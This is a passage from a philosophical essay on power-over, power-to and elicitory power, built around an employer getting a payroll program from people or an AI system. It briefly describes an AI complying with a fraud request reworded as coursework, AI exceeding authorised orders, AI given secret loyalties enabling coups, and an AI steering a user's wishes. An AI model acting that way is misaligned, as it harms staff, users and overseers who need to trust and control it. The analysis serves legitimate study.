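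M also concerns what the employee does, whereas Mara's power-to concerns what she ends up with. Suppose her order raises the chance that he writes a program from 2% to 98%, and that 70% of the programs he writes work. Her power over his conduct is 0.96, but the order raises her chance of getting a working program from him by only about 67 percentage points. If she could buy a ready-made program on Thursday evening with a 95% chance of success, she would hardly need her power over him.

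Dahl thinks that "A has power over B" is not very informative until we specify the power's base, means and scope. The base of Mara's power includes her right to dismiss the employee. The means are how she uses that base, such as by giving an order. The scope is what she can get him to do, which includes writing software but probably not painting her house. M depends heavily on the means. If a passing hint would raise his chance of writing the program only to 0.30, then M is 0.25 for hints and 0.85 for orders. Since power is a matter of what she can do, it seems natural to calculate M for the best means open to her, even if she is too polite to use them.

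We also can't always add these figures up. Dahl can make ten students come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police can keep about half the students who park near his office from overstaying. He sees no way to tell which of them has more power, because no single scale combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability. Comparing Mara's one programmer with a rival's fifty clerks raises the same problem.

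A record of who asked and who complied can also mislead. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what the senators did before each vote, so they took each senator's own vote as a sign of the side he had worked for. Dahl points out that this creates what he calls the problem of the chameleon, in which a senator who merely guessed how the majority would vote, and voted with it, would rank at the top.

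He gives a similar case from business. A company's top officials comply at once with every policy the president announces, but the head of sales suggested each of those policies to the president first. Mara could end up in the president's position with an AI system. If the system suggests each task and she approves it, anyone who reads a log of her instructions will see a system that does whatever she tells it.

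### Whether power-over is a form of power-to

Mara's power over her employee is clearly connected to her power to get a program, but it is less clear how. Pansardi argues that power-over and power-to are two aspects of a single concept of social power. People who separate them usually treat power-over as a relation between two people and power-to as a disposition of one person. Pansardi rejects this contrast because she thinks that attributing power-to to somebody also refers to social relations, so both phrases describe the same category of social facts.

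This fits Mara and her employee quite well. They have a single arrangement, made up of a contract, a wage and a general expectation that staff carry out reasonable orders. When we look at its effect on the employee, we call it Mara's power over him, and when we look at the program, we call it her power to get one. The result then shows a power that Mara has because of her place in the arrangement, though we can't describe any part of that power without mentioning the employee.

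One of Pansardi's arguments uses Dowding's test, which varies other people's preferences across possible worlds. Pansardi reasons that if those preferences affect whether Mara has the power, then the question is whether Mara can override them. Pansardi concludes that power over outcomes amounts to social power.

This seems too quick. If Mara learns to program, she will get a payroll program in nearly every one of Dowding's worlds, but mostly because the outcome depends little on anyone else's preferences. It would be odd to say that she overrides them. Pansardi could correctly answer that Mara still relies on other people to leave her computer alone and keep the electricity running, but a neighbour who refrains from stealing her laptop is not doing for her what the employee does.

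Morriss agrees that human interdependence is important, but he regards it as a substantive point about how people come to have their abilities, not a conceptual one about what "ability" means. Nobody can play the piano without oxygen, but we don't conclude that "she can play the piano" is partly a statement about oxygen. Similarly, Mara may be able to get a program only because somebody works for her, but we still attribute to her an ability to get a program.

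On this view, the result shows Mara's power-to however she got it, and whether she has power over anyone is a separate question. Morriss wants a narrower definition of power-over and a richer vocabulary for the ways people affect each other. Both would be useful here, because Mara might get somebody to write the program by ordering, paying, persuading or tricking them, and "power over" doesn't distinguish between these methods.

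The two positions differ more clearly in other cases. If Mara has complete power over an employee who cannot program, she can make him stay until midnight and still have no payroll on Friday. Or she may write the program herself and need no power over anybody. Pansardi can describe both cases, because she accepts that we can distinguish power-to from power-over in analysis. But once we have said which is present in each case, it isn't clear what we gain by insisting that they are aspects of one concept. Her position does discourage the common mistake of listing what an employer can achieve as though nobody else were involved.

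Battegazzorre (2017), in *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate*, looks for a position between the two sides. He reads Morriss's power-to as the broader concept, which includes every instance of power-over, but treats social power itself as a relation. He also stresses that B decides whether to comply, which the other two positions can obscure. Even someone who obeys under threat performs an act of will, though not a free one, and could have refused and taken the consequences.

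In Mara's case, this means she has the power to get a program, and her power over the employee is one way of having it. Here, though, the employee has to decide to follow her order, so the result reflects both her power and his compliance. This description seems right, but it does not tell us how much of the result to attribute to each of them, and perhaps nothing about the concept of power could.

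Battegazzorre adds a condition that Dahl's measure lacks. A true power relation exists only if B can form a realistic expectation of what A will do. He quotes the sociologist Dennis Wrong's example of a man with paranoid delusions who stays indoors for fear that his neighbours will attack him. We wouldn't say the neighbours have power over him. If Mara's employee writes the program because he baselessly believes she will otherwise have him arrested, M could be as high as 0.98, but on Battegazzorre's condition she doesn't have that kind of power over him.

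### Paying people to act

Mara's order works largely because she pays the employee. In *Wealth, Power, and Equality*, Lovett (2025) argues that wealth simply is power over other people, because a richer person can pay them to do what she wants. Money provides this power whether it is defined as the ability to affect people's behaviour, since they very often accept offers of money, or as the ability to affect their well-being.

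Lovett's argument does not require an existing job or a threat, so it implies that Mara can have power over people she has never met. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a freelance programmer would write her program for free, a 5% chance that he would do it for $50, and an 80% chance that he would do it for $2,000. If Mara can afford only $50, her power over him is 0.04. If she can afford $2,000, it is 0.79, although she may have no more skill or charm than before.

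Lovett argues that a person can have power over others even if she can't make their lives worse. In one example, you will die of a rare illness without regular doses of a cure, and the doctor who invented it will give it to you only if you become his servant. If he withholds it, he leaves you no worse off than you would have been without him, but he clearly has power over you. The example is a reply to some people who would object that an offer of money doesn't give anyone power over the freelancer, because it makes the freelancer's life better. It is convincing up to a point, but most freelancers can turn down $2,000 far more easily than a patient can turn down a cure.

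The freelancer also gets Mara to do something, since she would not otherwise have paid him $2,000. If there is a 96% chance that she pays when he delivers the program and a 1% chance when he doesn't, his power over her is 0.95 by Dahl's measure. So in an ordinary purchase, each party has power over the other. Lovett's complaint is about asymmetry, as with people like Jeff Bezos, who could hire almost anyone while almost nobody could hire him. Mara and the freelancer may not be unequal in this way.

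Lovett holds that the more it costs a person to exercise power over somebody, the less power she has over them. If $2,000 is most of Mara's savings, she has less power over the freelancer than a millionaire who makes him the same offer. Both can get the program, so we would miss this difference if we asked only whether they could get it. Mara may also have power over each of a hundred freelancers but only enough money to hire one, so we can't add her powers over them together and conclude that she could get a hundred programs.

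Lovett would presumably say that the freelancer's program shows Mara's power, even if the freelancer was delighted to have the work. Lovett thinks that someone who takes a job when he has decent alternatives may validly consent to his employer's power over him. Such consent removes the worker's complaint about the power, but the employer still has it. So for Lovett, a requester can have power over a willing helper, provided that her money explains his willingness.

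### How relying on a helper gives the helper power

So far Mara has been the one with power over others. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gives a theory that makes it just as easy to ask what power they have over her. He defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, and he claims that it equals B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

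B's dependence on A increases with how much B wants what A can help B get, and decreases with how easily B could get it elsewhere. Each party usually depends somewhat on the other, so each has some power over the other. Unlike Hobbes in the *Elements*, Emerson does not think equal powers cancel out. Two people who depend heavily and equally on each other may each have enormous influence over the other.

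Emerson leaves the question of exactly how wants and alternatives combine to empirical research, so these scores out of ten are only illustrative. Mara badly needs a program and the only programmer she knows is her employee, so her dependence on him is 8. He wants to keep his job but could find another, so his dependence on her is 6. Her power over him equals his dependence on her, which is 6, and his power over her is likewise 8. Although she is his boss, he has the advantage this week, and she has good reason to agree if he asks for Monday off.

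Now suppose Mara gets access to an AI system that can also write the program. Her dependence on the employee falls to 3, and so does his power over her. Her power over him is still 6, because it depends on his alternatives rather than hers. But if every other employer in town has access to the same system, he will find it harder to get another job, and his dependence on her might rise to 8. She would then have more power over him than before, even though she has done nothing to him.

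However, Mara now depends on the company that supplies the system. If she dismisses the employee and forgets whatever she knew about payroll, her dependence on the supplier might be 9, while the supplier barely depends on her single subscription. The supplier could double the price and she would probably pay. She has much more power to get programs than she once had, but much less say over the terms.

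Emerson lists four ways such a relation can become more equal. The weaker party can want the thing less, find another source for it, make the stronger party want more of what she offers, or cut off the stronger party's alternatives, typically by forming a coalition. Mara might do the wages by hand, keep an account with a second supplier, become a customer whose recommendation the supplier values, or bargain together with other customers. Emerson distinguishes these from what he calls cost reduction, in which people change their values so that meeting the stronger party's demands hurts less. If Mara merely stops minding the supplier's terms, she is still as dependent on the supplier as before.

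Emerson also says that power is a property of a relation, not of a person, and that "X has power" is empty until we add over whom. He is talking about power-over, so we can still ask whether the power to get a program is Mara's own. Whether she will have a program on Friday if she tries to get one is a question about her, even though we need to know about her employee and her supplier to answer it.

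### Rulers and the people who carry out their orders

The idea that people in charge depend on those who obey them is much older than Emerson. In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which he probably wrote in 1548 while still a student, the French judge Étienne de La Boétie wonders why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has "no other power than the power they give him" (trans. Harry Kurz, 1942). Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, finds it surprising that the few govern the many so easily. He concludes that rulers have only opinion to support them, since force is always on the side of the governed, and that this is as true of military despotisms as of free governments. In his example, a sultan might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards by their opinions.

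If they are right that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him, his achievements show their power at least as much as his own. But a single subject may have almost no power over him. Suppose a ruler has a thousand soldiers and needs 600 of them to follow an order. The order fails if 401 soldiers refuse, but one soldier's refusal affects only that soldier. The ruler therefore depends heavily on the soldiers as a group and hardly at all on any one of them. Unless they can coordinate, forming what Emerson calls a coalition, he has real power over each of them.

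La Boétie says that people go on obeying partly because tyrants train them in obedience and even adoration, and partly because a pyramid of people around the ruler profits from access to him. The ruler therefore has to satisfy some people directly, but only a fairly small group.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could free leaders from this need. Historically, anyone who wanted to seize or keep power illegitimately had to find many people willing to help, and soldiers and officials sometimes refused. If AI systems can do their work, a leader can replace people who might refuse with systems designed to be loyal to him alone. The ruler in the earlier example, who needed 600 of his thousand soldiers, would then no longer be stopped if 401 refused. *AI-Enabled Coups* also warns that somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties,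 and that a small group might have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

One reply is that the leader would still depend on people, only different ones. AI systems need chips, electricity, buildings and repairs, and the people who provide these could withhold them. This is a good reply if the leader has to govern for twenty years with roughly today's division of labour. It is weaker if machines take over more of the maintenance. It is also weaker if he needs the systems for only the few days a coup takes, because a power station's staff might not find out what they were supplying until it was over.

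Another reply is that AI systems could refuse as well. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves recommend rules against AI systems assisting with coups, along with audits for secret loyalties and wider sharing of capabilities. But soldiers each decide for themselves, so a ruler can seldom be sure of all of them, whereas copies of one AI model are likely to respond to an order in much the same way. If developers have trained the model well, their refusal could be a more reliable check than soldiers' consciences, but if someone has tampered with it, there may be no check at all.

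A leader may also be unable to control his AI workforce. If he replaced his generals with systems that carry out most orders but sometimes go beyond what he has authorised, he still couldn't rely on being obeyed, though for a different reason. This should not reassure other people much, because systems that don't reliably obey their leader may not obey anyone else either.

### Whether anyone can have power over an AI system

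If Mara tells an AI system to write her program, it is unclear whether she has power over the system or simply uses it. Dahl's subtraction does not settle this, because it would also give her power over a vending machine. If the system writes the program 90% of the time when she asks and never when she doesn't, M is 0.90, slightly more than for her ordinary employee. If a vending machine drops a can 97% of the time when she puts in a coin and never otherwise, M is 0.97. Dahl avoids this result by stipulating that power is a relation among people. He acknowledges that people ordinarily use the word more broadly, but he restricts it because relations among human beings are difficult enough to study.

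Emerson's definition of power refers to resistance, which is hard to identify in an AI system. On this definition, A's power over B shows only when A's demand runs counter to B's desires. Vending machines have no desires, and an AI system that writes an ordinary payroll program on request gives no sign of wanting to do anything else. But suppose Mara asks it for a program that quietly underpays her staff, and it refuses. She then rewords the request as an exercise for a course on fraud, and it complies. She may have overcome its resistance, or she may have done something more like jiggling the key in a stiff lock. Which description is correct depends on whether the system has desires, and its refusal alone does not establish that it does.

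The philosopher Rainer Forst proposes a different requirement. He holds that power is "noumenal", meaning roughly that it works through reasons recognised by the person subject to it. Mara's employee works late because he treats the risk of dismissal as a reason to. If an AI system can respond to reasons, it might be subject to power in this sense, while a vending machine could not be. But Besch argues in *Is Power Noumenal in Nature?* that Forst's claim describes either a trivial feature of power or a feature of only some forms of it. If Besch is right, showing that an AI system does not respond to reasons would not prove that nobody can have power over it.

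Battegazzorre's conditions are probably harder for an AI system to meet. The system would have to expect something from Mara and then comply by an act of will. A system that follows instructions because its developers trained it to may have no expectation about what she will do if it refuses, and in most cases she can do nothing to it except close the window. On the view that power is an ability to affect well-being, she has power over the system only if it can fare well or badly, which is an open question.

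Mara's chance of getting the program doesn't depend on how these questions are answered. If it is 90% when she asks, it is 90% whether the system is a tool or somebody she commands. So on Morriss's view, her power-to is the same in both cases. The classification would matter more to Pansardi, for whom power-to refers to social relations. If the system is a tool, these are Mara's relations with the supplier and with anyone else who could interfere, and we can describe her power without treating the system as a party to those relations.

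The classification also affects who gains power when Mara comes to rely on the system. Emerson's actors are persons and groups, so a woman who depends on a lift to reach her flat may well be in the power of the landlord who maintains it, but not of the lift itself. Likewise, if the AI system is a tool, its supplier gains all the power that comes from Mara's dependence. If the system has aims of its own and can withhold its work to pursue them, it gains some of that power.

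Lovett thinks that people have a moral claim against being subject to others' power, and that this claim is stronger the better a being can reason about its ends and means. A rock has no such claim, and a being with minimal rational capacities has a very weak one. He does not discuss AI systems, but if a system had these capacities to a high degree, his argument would give us a reason to object to Mara's power over it, though not to deny that she has that power.

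In either case, the supplier has more power over the system than Mara does. If the supplier changes the system so that it declines payroll work, her 90% falls to nearly zero, however well she phrases the request. Her employee also answers to others, such as a court that could forbid him to write an illegal program. But the court would have to threaten him with a penalty, and he could still defy it, whereas the supplier can change what the system is disposed to do.

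## Getting outcomes through willing or unrequested help

Mara doesn't pay her friend and can't threaten him, but if she asks him for a payroll program, he is glad to write one. She has no power over him, so on a theory that treats all social power as power over somebody, she would have no social power here. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh avoids this result by including assistance separately in his definition of social power.

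### Power with a willing helper

Abizadeh's analysis of social power uses four variables. V stands for the agent who has the power within a particular social structure, O for the outcomes she can bring about, X for the agents who help her, and Y for any who resist but fail to stop her.

Here V is Mara, O is her having a working payroll program by Friday, and X is her friend. Y is empty because nobody objects, and Abizadeh allows either X or Y to be empty. The social structure also matters, because the same friendship would be less useful to Mara if the friend's contract gave his employer the rights to all the software he writes, even at home.

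Suppose the friend had half promised to spend the week painting the kitchen with his flatmate, who tries to talk him out of writing the program. The flatmate then belongs to Y. Mara gets her program despite the flatmate, but she gives him no orders and may never have met him, so it would be odd to say she has power over him. Abizadeh thinks writers since Weber have often confused power despite resistance with power over a person, and that this is why so many of them believe all social power is power-over.

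He names three ways to exercise power-with: joint intentional action, strategic coordination and non-strategic coordination. Mara and her friend act jointly if they sit down on Tuesday evening to finish the program, and she explains the overtime rules while he writes the code. They coordinate strategically if they have no shared plan but each acts on a guess about the other. For example, she looks up the tax rates because she expects him to need them, and he starts on the deductions because he expects her to have the rates ready. Non-strategic coordination requires neither a shared plan nor guesses about the others. If forty small employers, unaware of each other, write to a software company asking for a payroll feature, the company may add it because so many asked.

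It is less clear that the forty employers each have power. In earlier work on voting, Abizadeh argued that a person has more power when the people around her are disposed to act in concert with her, even if she has no power over them. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, dispute this. They imagine a place where 2,000,001 white voters always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters always vote against it, so no single vote ever decides the result. On Abizadeh's measure, a vote for the winning side has some efficacy even when it isn't decisive, but less as the majority grows. But a white voter who votes for white supremacy joins 2,000,000 others, and a black voter who switched sides would join 2,000,001, so their votes would have almost exactly the same efficacy.

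The white voter counts as more powerful only if we assume that the other white voters would have changed their votes along with his. Ingham and Kolodny see no good reason to assume this, because nobody's vote influences anyone else's in the example. By the same reasoning, Mara is lucky that 39 other employers want the feature, but their letters don't give her more power unless those employers would have asked for something else if she had.

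Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, raises a different objection, that the four-place analysis turns all agential power into social power. If Mara boils an egg alone in her kitchen, she effects an outcome with nobody's assistance and despite nobody's resistance. Under the analysis, the places for assistance and resistance can both be empty, so boiling the egg counts as an exercise of social power.

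Kolodny proposes that V's social power with respect to an outcome O is her capacity to effect O with the assistance of partners X, thereby affecting patients Y. Patients are the people whom the outcome affects. The friend is still Mara's partner, and her patients are the staff who get their wages on Friday. This definition doesn't mention resistance, so the flatmate no longer has a role as someone who resists, but he may still be a patient because he has to paint the kitchen by himself.

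Abizadeh's later work offers a possible answer to the egg case. He says that even the power to lift boulders is partly social, because other people have to be disposed not to stop you. This is true, but if it makes the egg case social, then "social" no longer distinguishes it from the payroll case. Kolodny's version seems better in this respect. It also draws attention to the staff, who are easy to forget when we ask only how much of the power belongs to Mara and how much to her friend.

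On both analyses, the power is Mara's and the friend is a condition of it. But we could equally put the friend in the place of V and list Mara as his assistant, and neither analysis provides a way to divide the power between them. An AI system raises a further problem, because X can only stand for agents. If the system isn't an agent, it is part of the background, like Mara's laptop, and she counts as getting her program with assistance only from the people who run the system.

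### Luck and decisiveness

Neither analysis covers the relative who writes the program unasked, because both concern power that people exercise by acting. Brian Barry, a political philosopher, would say that Mara is simply lucky. Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund quote his definitions in *Power and Luck*. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much that probability increases if you do try. Together they make up success:

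success = luck + decisiveness

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the friend offers to write the program before Mara mentions it, and a 70% chance that he writes it if she asks. Her luck is 0.10, her decisiveness is 0.60 and her success is 0.70. With the relative there is a 95% chance that she gets a program whether she asks or not, so her luck and her success are both 0.95 and her decisiveness is zero. (The subtraction is the same as Dahl's, applied to what Mara gets instead of what the helper does.)

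Barry does not equate power with decisiveness in the actual situation. An actor has more power, he says, the wider the range of unfavourable preferences on other people's part over which she is still decisive. We therefore need to know what would happen if her helpers felt differently. Here are some invented probabilities that Mara gets her program:

| Helper's attitude | Friend, not asked | Friend, asked | Employee, not asked | Employee, asked |
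|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Indifferent | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Reluctant | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Hostile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Asking the friend makes a large difference only if he is indifferent, while asking the employee does so unless he is already keen. If the friend is keen this week and the employee is reluctant, Mara is more likely to succeed by asking the friend (0.95 versus 0.85), but by Barry's standard she has more power in the employee's case. She also has more power in the employee's case by Dowding's definition, which averages her success across other people's possible preferences. If the four attitudes are equally likely, she scores 0.475 with the friend and 0.80 with the employee.

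Barry treats countries the same way. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get what it wants more often. That would make Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, but not more powerful.

This works well for a neighbour's passing whim, but less well for a friend who has helped Mara for twenty years and would be surprised if she went to anyone else. His attitude is his own and he could change it, but she can plan around it much as she plans around the employee's contract, and she may have done a great deal to earn it. If this friend is very unlikely to be hostile, giving "hostile" the same weight as "keen" understates what she can count on.

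Dowding accepts that some luck is lasting. He calls people systematically lucky when the structure of society gets them what they want without their having to act, and he says this kind of luck is closer to fortune or destiny than to chance. His main example is capitalists, who get the policies they prefer because governments that want to be re-elected soon cannot risk the disruption of moving to a socialist economy. Dowding regards whether capitalists also have power, or are only lucky, as a separate empirical matter that depends on whether they can respond when somebody challenges their interests.

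Lukes and Haglund reply in *Power and Luck* that capitalists constrain politicians just by doing ordinary business, because the economy and therefore the next election depend on where they invest. They also point out that capitalists in Scandinavia benefit less from the political system than capitalists elsewhere. Past political choices produced that difference, and someone who calls it luck has stopped looking for those choices. Their further complaint that "luck" explains nothing is partly about the word, since Dowding does explain why capitalists do well and says plainly that he doesn't mean chance. The point about history is stronger, because someone's position can look like an accident at any given moment and still be the result of other people's efforts to keep her in it.

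In Dowding's terms, Mara might be systematically lucky in a small way. Suppose everyone in her family takes care of her problems because she is the eldest daughter, usually before she mentions them. The relative who writes her program is one of many who have helped her like this. Her younger sister never gets the same treatment and would probably call Mara's advantage power rather than luck.

### Getting what one wants without acting

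Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, sides with the sister in cases like this. He imagines a mafia godfather whose henchmen work out what he would want and do it. When a police officer starts building a case against him, they kill the officer without telling him there was a problem. If there was a 95% chance of this happening without any effort from the godfather, on Barry's formula he had a lot of luck and almost no decisiveness. A small-time crook who has to bribe and plead with his men would be more decisive. But the crook would envy the godfather, who is so powerful that he gets what he wants without saying a word.

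Abizadeh calls this elicitory power, the power to obtain welcome outcomes other than through one's intentional actions. When someone has it because of her position in a social structure, he calls it structural power. He contrasts it with agential power, which people exercise by acting, and uses three tests to tell them apart.

The welcome test applies to both kinds. After the event, we ask whether the agent favoured the outcome, and before it, whether the outcome would come about if she favoured it. A man who takes out his wallet to give to a beggar, and is robbed because a thief sees it, has helped to cause the robbery, but he hasn't exercised power, because he didn't want to be robbed. An undercover police officer who shows his wallet to lure a known mugger does exercise power when the mugger takes the bait. The test also covers people who dislike having power. John Stuart Mill deplored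 the legal power that Victorian marriage gave him over his wife, but he still had it, because he would have got his way if he had wanted to.

Agential power must also pass two further tests. Under the intentional action test, the outcome must come about through something the agent does intentionally. Under the linkage test, her favouring the outcome must help explain why she acted. Abizadeh doesn't require her to intend the outcome. In one case, a film producer coerces actresses into sex, which makes everyone on set afraid to disagree with him. Years later he goes to prison for the coercion. He intended neither result, but he liked the deference, and this was part of a more general wish to subordinate women, which explains what he did. Creating the deference was therefore an exercise of his power, while bringing about his imprisonment was not.

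The linkage test is quite easy to pass. A prime minister who follows correct procedure and doesn't care which consequences follow can still pass it if she wants her decisions to take effect and this desire helps explain her action. Abizadeh says she exercises power even when she brings about side effects she regrets, if they belong to a package she favours overall. This seems right for prime ministers, who could otherwise disown most of what they do.

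Mara passes all three tests when she asks her friend for a program and he writes it. When the relative writes it unasked, she can pass only the welcome test, so any power she has is elicitory.

One objection to elicitory power is that the godfather must have acted at some point, or must be ready to act. Abizadeh replies that if the godfather's men fear him because of things he did years ago, he exercised agential power then and no longer needs to. Abizadeh concedes that if the godfather firmly intends to punish any failure, he is exercising agential power by keeping watch, but notes that he may never have thought about what he would do. His power also does not depend on being able to take revenge, because it would work just as well if his men only believed he could.

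In other versions of the case, nobody fears the godfather. He might be a figurehead whose men serve him because rival gangs would destroy them if he fell, and because following one man's wishes keeps them from working at cross-purposes. Or he might be old and bedridden, with men so used to serving him that they can't imagine another life. Abizadeh also describes a prophet so charismatic that her admirers satisfy her wishes before she knows she has them. She offers them no reward, and they enjoy serving her.

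He also gives the example of a society where most people attend closely to how light-skinned people want to be treated. A darker-skinned person there might buy skin-lightening cream to get the same treatment. If it works, that person has exercised agential power. Light-skinned people get the same result with no effort, and it would be strange to call them merely lucky while calling the person who has to imitate them powerful. The example makes Barry's division look doubtful, because people can count as more powerful on Barry's measure for having to work for what others get anyway.

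### The difference between eliciting help and merely benefiting

Abizadeh agrees with Barry that some people merely benefit from what others do. If your neighbour happens to splash water on your parched garden, you haven't exercised any power. Even a reliable benefit may not amount to power. Someone who gets clean water every day from a system that needs no maintenance in her lifetime has no power over what comes out of the tap, because if she preferred kombucha she would still get water. Abizadeh therefore distinguishes power from benefit by whether the outcomes would vary with the person's preferences.

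His test divides the case of Mara's relative into two. One relative might enjoy writing payroll programs and send them to everybody in the family. Mara then has a 95% chance of having one by Friday, whether she wants one or would rather do the wages by hand. Another relative might pay close attention to Mara and do whatever she seems to need. The chance is then 95% if she wants a program and perhaps 5% if she doesn't. Barry's formula gives Mara the same score in both cases, with luck of 0.95 and decisiveness of zero, because she tries in neither. On Abizadeh's view, she has elicitory power with the attentive relative, because what she gets depends on what she wants, but merely benefits from the other.

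This seems to be the best reply to Barry, and it explains what is wrong with calling the godfather lucky. It doesn't follow that elicitory power is always unfair. Abizadeh points out that a society could share it equally, for instance through a norm of giving up one's seat to anyone who has trouble standing.

He also thinks people can have power over outcomes they play no part in causing. A farmer with a rainmaking machine plans to switch it on if the day stays dry, but it rains naturally, so she leaves it off. She didn't cause the rain, but she ensured there would be some. Mara could do the same with either relative. If she checks on Wednesday that the program is coming along, and plans to buy a ready-made one on Thursday if it isn't, she is exercising agential power even if she only ends up checking.

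The hardest case to accept combines this idea with elicitory power. A small business owner wants low corporate taxes but cannot move away because of his family. Hundreds of other owners in the area can move, so the government keeps taxes low to stop them leaving. Nothing about this owner affects its decision. But if the economy changed so that small businesses needed educated workers and wanted higher taxes to pay for schools, he would want higher taxes too, and the government would raise them. Abizadeh concludes that the outcome varies with the owner's preferences and that the owner has structural power.

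Ingham and Kolodny's article on voting, published two years before Abizadeh described this owner, contains a strong objection. They describe Jones, who prays for rain only on mornings when he has read a forecast of rain. It nearly always rains when he prays and hardly ever when he doesn't, but nobody would say that he can make it rain. We get the wrong answer if we reason backwards and suppose that if he had prayed today, it would have been because the forecast was for rain. To find out what power he has, we should hold the forecast fixed and change only whether he prays.

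The immobile owner seems to be in the same position as Jones. If he alone came to want higher taxes, the tax rate would not change. His preferences match the outcome only because the economy shapes both. *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, the title of Dowding's later reply to his critics, fits the owner and his fellow capitalists better than Abizadeh's description does. However, the objection does not count against the godfather's power. If only his wishes changed, his men would notice and act differently.

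### Effective freedom and control

In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen similarly distinguishes effective freedom, which is getting what one would choose, from control, which is directing what happens oneself. Other people may have control without reducing a person's effective freedom, as long as they systematically do what she would choose, and do it because she would choose it. The last condition excludes Jones, the immobile business owner and the relative who sends everyone a program, but not the relative who attends to what Mara needs.

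Sen had earlier explained what he calls indirect liberty using the case of an unconscious accident victim whose doctor has to pick a treatment. Sen holds that if the doctor picks what the victim would have chosen, rather than what the doctor thinks best, this serves the victim's liberty, although the victim controls nothing.

Critics have objected that this confuses being free with being well served. G. A. Cohen thought Sen stretched the word "freedom" when he applied it to people whom others had rid of malaria. They are better off, but they didn't become so by exercising any freedom. Someone who cares mainly about control could say much the same about the accident victim, who had a considerate doctor but made no decision. Sen can reply that requiring control is worse, because an unconscious person would then have no liberty to respect, and it would make no difference to his liberty whether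 the doctor followed his wishes or ignored them.

Philip Pettit objected in 2001 that a person who depends on other people's favour to get what she prefers isn't free, because they could withdraw it. Sen replied in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) by comparing three situations of a disabled woman who cannot leave her house unaided. In the first, nobody helps her. In the second, volunteers or helpers from a social security scheme always take her out when she wants to go. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. A theory concerned only with dependence counts her as unfree in the first two situations. Sen thinks this misses an enormous change in her life, since with the helpers she can go out whenever she likes.

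Mara's friend is like the volunteers, and her employee is like the servants. Sen seems right that Mara can do far more with a dependable friend than with nobody, and Pettit seems right that she still lacks something if the friend can stop whenever he likes. Sen also accepts that control matters. We can therefore say that the friend greatly increases Mara's effective freedom but gives her little control, without deciding which of these is "really" freedom.

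### An AI system that acts on a predicted wish

Suppose Mara's AI system can read her email and calendar. It predicts that she will want a payroll program and has one ready for her the next morning. She is delighted, but she never asked for it. She was lucky on Barry's formula and had no control on Sen's distinction. Whether she had effective freedom or elicitory power depends on what the system would have done if she had wanted something else.

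We can't learn this from how often its predictions are right. Suppose 90 of 100 small employers want a payroll program and the other 10 prefer to do the wages by hand. One system writes a program for everybody and is right 90 times. Another studies each employer's messages and judges correctly nine times out of ten, whichever the employer prefers. It writes a program for 81 of the 90 who want one and leaves nine of the other 10 alone, so it is also right 90 times. The first system would write Mara a program whatever she wanted, like the woman who gets water when she would rather have kombucha. With the second, her chance of getting a program is 90% if she wants one and 10% if she doesn't.

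Many predictions will fall somewhere in between. A system might have learned that employers with more than ten staff usually want a program and that smaller ones usually don't. Its behaviour would then vary with what employers across the town want, but it wouldn't respond to Mara if she differed from others in her position. If she has twelve staff and likes doing wages by hand, she gets a program anyway. She is then like the immobile business owner, who gets what he wants only as long as the others want it too. A predicted outcome therefore shows a person's power only if the prediction depends on her own wishes, and not just on facts that usually go with them.

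Mara has somewhat more power if she chose this arrangement herself, for example by switching on a setting that lets the system act without asking, knowing that she could cancel anything she disliked. She exercised agential power in setting it up, and by Abizadeh's reasoning about the godfather's reputation, this put her in a position to get things passively now. If she also checks the system's actions each morning, intending to cancel any she doesn't want, she is keeping watch as the farmer does, so her power is still partly agential. But if the system does four hundred things a day and she looks at three of them, her checking hardly makes her power agential.

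It is also unclear which wish the system should predict. Mara might not have thought about the payroll at all on Tuesday. The charismatic prophet's admirers anticipate wishes she isn't yet aware of, and Abizadeh counts that as her power, which seems fair if the wishes already exist in some form. It is harder to say that the program tracks Mara's wishes if a spreadsheet or the name of a good bookkeeper would have pleased her just as much on Wednesday.

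### When the system has shaped the wish

A prediction can also be right because the system made it come true. Suppose the system has a payroll program ready on Monday. For two days it works remarks into its replies about how often people make mistakes when they do wages by hand, and by Wednesday Mara badly wants a program. She then finds one waiting. (Researchers have begun to look for real AI chats that distort users' judgements, so the example isn't far-fetched.)

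She passes the welcome test after the event because she favours the outcome. She also passes a test of whether the outcome varies with her wishes, if we reason backwards from a wish to its cause. Had she wanted a spreadsheet, it would have been because the system had one ready and had spent two days praising spreadsheets, so she would have got one. Her wish matches the outcome, and the better the system is at influencing her, the closer the match. If matching were enough for power, a system could give people unlimited power by making them want whatever it was about to do.

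This case has the same structure as Jones's, with the system's plan in place of the weather forecast. If the system had done the same things on Monday and Tuesday, but its remarks hadn't moved Mara and she still preferred to do the wages by hand, she would have got a program anyway. What she gets doesn't depend on what she wants, so she has no power over it, however pleased she is.

A system might instead influence Mara's wishes but then act on whatever she ends up wanting. It talks her into wanting a payroll program, but it would have made a spreadsheet if she had ended up wanting one. Her wish then explains the outcome, as the godfather's wishes do, and she has elicitory power. But whoever designed the system's remarks also has power over the outcome. Abizadeh notes that shaping the preferences of people with structural power can be a good way to get what you want, so a henchman who could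 influence the godfather's wishes would need little power of his own.

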